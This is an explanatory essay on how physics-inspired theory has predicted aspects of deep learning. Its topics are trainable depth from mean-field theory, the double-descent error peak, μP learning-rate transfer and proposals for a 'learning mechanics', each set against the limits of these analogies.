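A fitted curve describes networks already trained. Reasoning about very large systems did better than curve fitting on three questions: how deep a network can be and still train, where its error peaks, and what learning rate suits a model too expensive to tune. But engineers at Baidu made the first broad measurements of scaling laws by fitting, and the best theoretical prediction of a scaling exponent, from the statistics of text, was still less precise than a line fitted to a few small training runs.

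### How deep can a signal travel?

Training starts from random weights. If a deep network with these weights garbles its input so badly that the output carries no useful information about it, the network has nothing to learn from. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues studied this problem in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) using mean-field theory, which replaces the many separate influences on a unit with their overall statistics.

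Each neuron in their networks adds up n inputs, multiplied by random weights with variance σ_w²/n, and then adds a random constant called a bias, with variance σ_b². It passes the sum through a function such as tanh. When n is large, the sum is approximately normally distributed, so the theory only has to track its variance q from one layer to the next:

q(next layer) = σ_w² · ⟨tanh²(√q · z)⟩ + σ_b².

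Here z is a standard normal variable and the angle brackets mean an average over it. The variance soon settles at a fixed value q*. A small difference between two inputs then changes in each layer by the factor

χ = σ_w² · ⟨tanh′(√q* · z)²⟩,

where tanh′ is the slope of tanh and the size of the difference is its squared length. If χ is below 1, differences die out and all inputs end up looking the same, which is the ordered phase. If χ is above 1, nearly identical inputs end up very different, which is the chaotic phase. Simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer closely followed the theory. The variance settled within about four layers, while the correlation between two inputs took about 20.

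This is closer to a textbook phase transition than most examples in machine learning, although it occurs in untrained networks. The control parameter is σ_w, the order parameter is the difference that remains between two inputs after many layers, and the change sharpens as very wide networks get deeper.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned it into a prediction about training. They showed that the correlation between two inputs approaches its final value as e^(−l/ξ), where l is the number of layers. In the ordered phase, the depth scale is ξ = −1/ln χ, which is about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and 99.5 for χ = 0.99, and becomes infinite at χ = 1. The gradients sent backwards through the network during training also change by a factor of χ per layer, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. Schoenholz and colleagues therefore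 proposed that a network can be trained only if its depth is not much greater than ξ.

They tested this on networks with 10 to 300 layers and a range of weight variances, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Networks were trainable up to a depth of about 6ξ, where the signal has shrunk about 400-fold. The same boundary appeared with both data sets, two optimisers and different lengths of training. The theory predicted the shape of the boundary but not the factor of 6, which they took from their results and could not explain.

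Dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, was a harder test of the theory. With dropout, two copies of the same input no longer stay identical. The theory predicts that any amount of dropout removes the critical point and keeps ξ finite, even where the gradients keep a stable size. Judging by gradient size alone, there would be no limit on depth there. In the experiments, switching off 1% of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks* (2019) later reported a more precise formula for this limit.

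### Ten thousand layers

Schoenholz and colleagues ended with a "somewhat bold hypothesis" that the same critical point would govern many other types of network. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018), Xiao, Bahri, Schoenholz and colleagues studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, and derived exactly the same boundary between order and chaos. The 6ξ line again marked the limit of trainable depth when they trained these networks on MNIST. This is stronger evidence than the original experiment, because the factor of 6 came from a different kind of network.

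Mean-field theory controls only the average growth of a signal, so a signal can still grow in some directions and shrink in others. To prevent this, Xiao and colleagues also made each layer's weights orthogonal, which preserves a signal's length in every direction. Their first version reached 100% training accuracy at great depth, but test accuracy fell as they added layers.

The theory suggested the reason was that a filter with equally strong random weights at every position mixes neighbouring pixels, so patterns that vary across the image gradually fade. For a filter three pixels wide on a row of 32 pixels, the formula implies that even the smoothest such pattern loses 1.3% of its strength per layer, or almost two thirds every 78 layers. To prevent this, the researchers distributed the starting weights unevenly across the filter. They then trained networks of up to 10,000 layers and reported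 no loss of performance with depth.

Engineers had already solved much of the practical problem. In 1998, Yann LeCun and colleagues published a rule that made the starting weights proportional to one over the square root of the width, as follows from the central limit theorem. By 2016 some of the best image classifiers had hundreds of layers, thanks to residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and batch normalisation, which rescales signals during training. The idea of starting near the edge of chaos was also older than the mean-field papers.

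The theory added the right coefficient for LeCun's rule, a formula for the trainable depth away from the critical point, and the prediction about dropout. None of these came from fitting a curve to trained networks. But the original theory didn't cover the ReLU, one of the most common activation functions, and a network that can be trained can still be inaccurate. The networks of Schoenholz and colleagues got only 55% of the CIFAR-10 test images right. Modern language models still use residual connections and normalisation.

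### A peak where the data just fit

The perceptron from the early physics literature also gives a less familiar prediction. Suppose a teacher perceptron labels αN random examples +1 or −1, and a student with N continuous weights learns from them by least squares. The student chooses the weights that bring its weighted sums closest to the labels. If several choices fit exactly, it takes the one with the smallest weights.

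Let R be the cosine of the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's. The error on new examples is then (1/π) arccos R, and for large N

R² = 2α(1 − α) / (π − 2α) if α is below 1,

R² = 2(α − 1) / (2α + π − 4) if α is above 1.

| Examples per weight, α | Error on new examples |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 38% |
| 0.62 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 38% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 37% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 10 | 8% |

Between about 0.62 and 1 examples per weight, more data makes the student worse. At exactly one example per weight, the student does no better than guessing. Beyond that, its error falls again.

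A weighted sum varies continuously, but the labels are only +1 or −1, and the mismatch acts like noise. With fewer examples than weights, many settings of the weights fit the labels exactly, and the setting with the smallest weights is usually harmless. With more examples than weights, no setting fits exactly, and much of the noise averages out. When there are as many examples as weights, only one setting fits exactly, and its weights are usually huge because it has to reproduce the noise. For n examples, N weights and noise of variance s², the extra squared error is about s²N/(n − N) when n is larger than N, and s²n/(N − n) when it is smaller. Both expressions become infinite when n equals N.

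A model can also cross this threshold by gaining weights while the data stay the same. As it does, its test error falls, rises to a peak where the model can just fit the training data, and falls again. Textbooks usually showed a single U-shaped curve, in which error keeps rising once a model is too flexible. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named the full pattern "double descent" in 2019. In 2020 Marco Loog and colleagues pointed out that physicists had calculated such a peak around 1990.

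That calculation came before the modern data, located the peak exactly, and contradicted the simpler U-shaped curve. But it had little influence as a forecast, and other researchers had to rediscover the effect decades later. Much of the credit also belongs to mathematics, since the formula that applies when there are more examples than weights is close to a standard result about regression. Physicists helped by taking seriously the case with more weights than examples, which textbooks advised avoiding.

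Huang and Deng list this threshold among the phase transitions of deep learning because the variance of the fitted model becomes infinite there. But the divergence depends on the training method. Weight decay keeps the peak finite, and the right amount can remove it.

### A learning rate for a model too large to tune

Training diverges if the learning rate is too high and wastes compute if it is too low. Developers can try many values on a small model but not on one that takes months to train. The 2020 scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues set the learning rate with a fitted rule of thumb, 0.003239 − 0.0001395 · ln N, where N is the number of parameters. The formula gives a learning rate of zero at about 12 billion parameters, and the researchers warned that it would break down above 10 billion. GPT-3, which OpenAI published the same year, had 175 billion.

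An analysis of very wide networks gives a better rule for setting the learning rate. A neuron in a hidden layer adds up n terms, where n is the width. The weights start out random, so the terms partly cancel and their sum grows only as √n. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the combined effect of the changes grows in proportion to n. The common optimiser Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. The learning rate for hidden layers must therefore be proportional to 1/n to keep the total effect the same as the network gets wider. If 0.008 works best at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.00025 at a width of 8,192.

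The weights of the final layer must also start smaller than usual, in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed in 2021 that any scaling of these settings that neither blows up nor becomes trivial leads to one of two limits. The internal features either stay frozen during training or keep changing however wide the network is. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, produces the second limit.

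In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested whether settings found on a small model would work on a large one. For transformers trained on WikiText-2, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider under the usual scaling but stayed almost constant under μP. They also tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the training run.

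This is the most useful advance prediction of the three. The theory set the exponent before the large run, and a wrong exponent would have led to poor results. The prediction also improved on the simplest alternative, copying the small model's learning rate unchanged.

The theory is still incomplete because it describes infinitely wide networks and does not predict the width at which a model's best settings stop changing. Simon and colleagues point out that real models' widths are far smaller than their data sets, so the proofs cannot fully explain how well the method works. Later studies suggest that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as it gets wider and largely determine the best settings. For depth, theorists have proposed multiplying each layer's contribution by either 1/L or 1/√L in a network with L layers. The two rules lead to different solutions, and it is not yet clear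 which is more important.

It is hard to divide the credit between physics and other fields. Physicists often ask which quantities should stay fixed as a system grows, and Simon and colleagues compare μP to the Reynolds number, which indicates whether flow in a pipe will be smooth or turbulent. But the derivation of μP relies mainly on probability theory, and the large tests required engineers with a lot of compute.

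### Why physical intuition might transfer

In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, the theoretical physicist Daniel Roberts (2021) gives a general argument for expecting more results like these. He starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, nine black-and-white pixels can form 512 images, and there are about 10¹⁵⁴ ways to sort those images into two classes. Learning an arbitrary one of these sortings would require memorising it. Learning works because the problems people care about have structure.

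Roberts argues that physics is learnable for the same reason. A hundred magnetic units could interact in about 10³⁰ combinations. If they interact only in pairs, there are 4,950 possible interactions, and if each unit on a line interacts only with its neighbours, there are about 100. If every neighbouring pair also interacts with the same strength, a single number describes the whole system. Roberts calls this sparsity.

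A very wide random neural network has a sparse statistical description. Fully describing a network's outputs on D inputs could require about 2^D numbers, but at infinite width the outputs are normally distributed, so about D² numbers are enough, one for each pair of inputs. The first correction for finite width adds interactions among four neurons and requires about D⁴ numbers. The size of this correction is proportional to L/n, the ratio of depth to width. Roberts concludes that a good network has a small but non-zero ratio. If the ratio is zero, the network learns no new features, and if it is large, random differences between starting weights dominate.

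He also treats each layer as a step of the renormalization group that replaces fine details of the input with coarser ones. In this picture, activation functions fall into universality classes, and a few coefficients determine how each function behaves in a deep network.

The ratio L/n helps show when infinite-width theory should fail. It is less useful for predicting which networks will be good, because almost any practical design has a ratio that is "small but non-zero". The theory's description is also sparse only in a relative sense. For a million inputs, D² is 10¹², more than the number of parameters in GPT-3, although these numbers can be calculated from the theory instead of measured. Much of the magnet's simplicity comes from its regular layout in space, which has no obvious counterpart in a network trained on text.

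### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning is emerging and will resemble the branches of mechanics in physics. This theory, which they call learning mechanics, would predict overall properties of training from first principles without interpreting every weight. They think deep learning researchers have an advantage over most scientists because they know the exact rule by which a network changes and can record every weight at every step.

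One example involves the curvature of the loss. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature h, a training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained several networks using the whole data set at every step. The largest curvature rose during training and then stayed close to 2/η. This threshold has no fitted constants, but theorists worked out only afterwards why the curvature stays near it and training doesn't diverge. Nobody has explained the initial rise quantitatively for realistic networks.

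Simon and colleagues also reply to several objections, the first being that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They answer that many of the phenomena to explain have appeared only recently, in large networks, that the field has grown, and that major sciences often took decades to develop. These points make the past failure less discouraging but don't show that the search will succeed.

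Another objection is that solvable models are far simpler than language models. Defenders of the approach reply that partial theories can be useful long before a complete one exists. The transfer of learning rates supports this well. They also cite scaling laws, but this example is less convincing because researchers measured these laws before they had a theory of them.

Simon and colleagues argue that deep learning needs its own physics, biology and psychology, in response to critics who say that a model's overall behaviour is what matters. Learning mechanics would be the physics, and the study of internal circuits would be the biology. Other critics want a theory of data instead of learning mechanics, but Simon and colleagues say that both are necessary. They also think that humans working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs than AI systems working alone, though some people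 expect AI systems to understand themselves before humans understand them. In their view, people need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems.

One part of their programme is the discretization hypothesis, which says that a real network is a rough approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model's grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. If so, finite size should save resources but usually make performance worse. The hypothesis would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

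Roberts's claim that infinitely wide networks cannot learn features seems to offer such a benefit, but it depends on the usual scaling of the weights. With μP, features continue to change even at infinite width. Roberts therefore disagrees with Simon and colleagues about which infinite network is the right starting point, and the success of μP favours their choice.

They also list ten open problems that they expect a theory to be able to solve within the next decade, including predicting scaling exponents from first principles. This gives critics a rough deadline for judging the programme.

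### Where the analogy can mislead

The comparison between a loss function and the energy of a physical system is only approximate. Huang and Deng note that the loss depends on the data and can change with the training procedure. Their example is an influential argument based on spin glasses, which are magnets with random interactions. The argument suggested that poor local minima are extremely rare in large networks, so training seldom gets stuck in one. It assumes that certain variables are independent and that the parameters are redundant in a particular way, and nobody has verified these assumptions for practical networks.

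Physicists who work on AI safety warn that theorists like simple models and often start by assuming that everything is normally distributed, which may be a poor guide to web text and undisclosed engineering choices. They add that physical intuition is reliable partly because generations of experiments have corrected it, and AI does not yet have that experimental history. They still think the physics approach is promising, but they caution against letting one discipline define good science for a young field.

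Engineers also keep changing how networks are designed and trained, whereas iron atoms always behave the same way. A new activation function, optimiser or training stage can invalidate a calculation. Researchers had to extend the original mean-field theory to cover convolutional networks, and its formulas don't carry over directly to every activation function.

This does not rule out a theory. Roberts points out, as do Simon and colleagues, that thermodynamics grew out of the study of steam engines. It outlasted many changes in their design. Engineers can also change a network to make a theory more accurate, which physicists cannot do with iron. Setting the starting weights to their critical values keeps signals in the range that mean-field theory describes, and μP makes wide networks behave more like their infinite limit. But the developers of commercial models often keep their recipes secret,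 so outsiders cannot check whether a given theory applies to those models.
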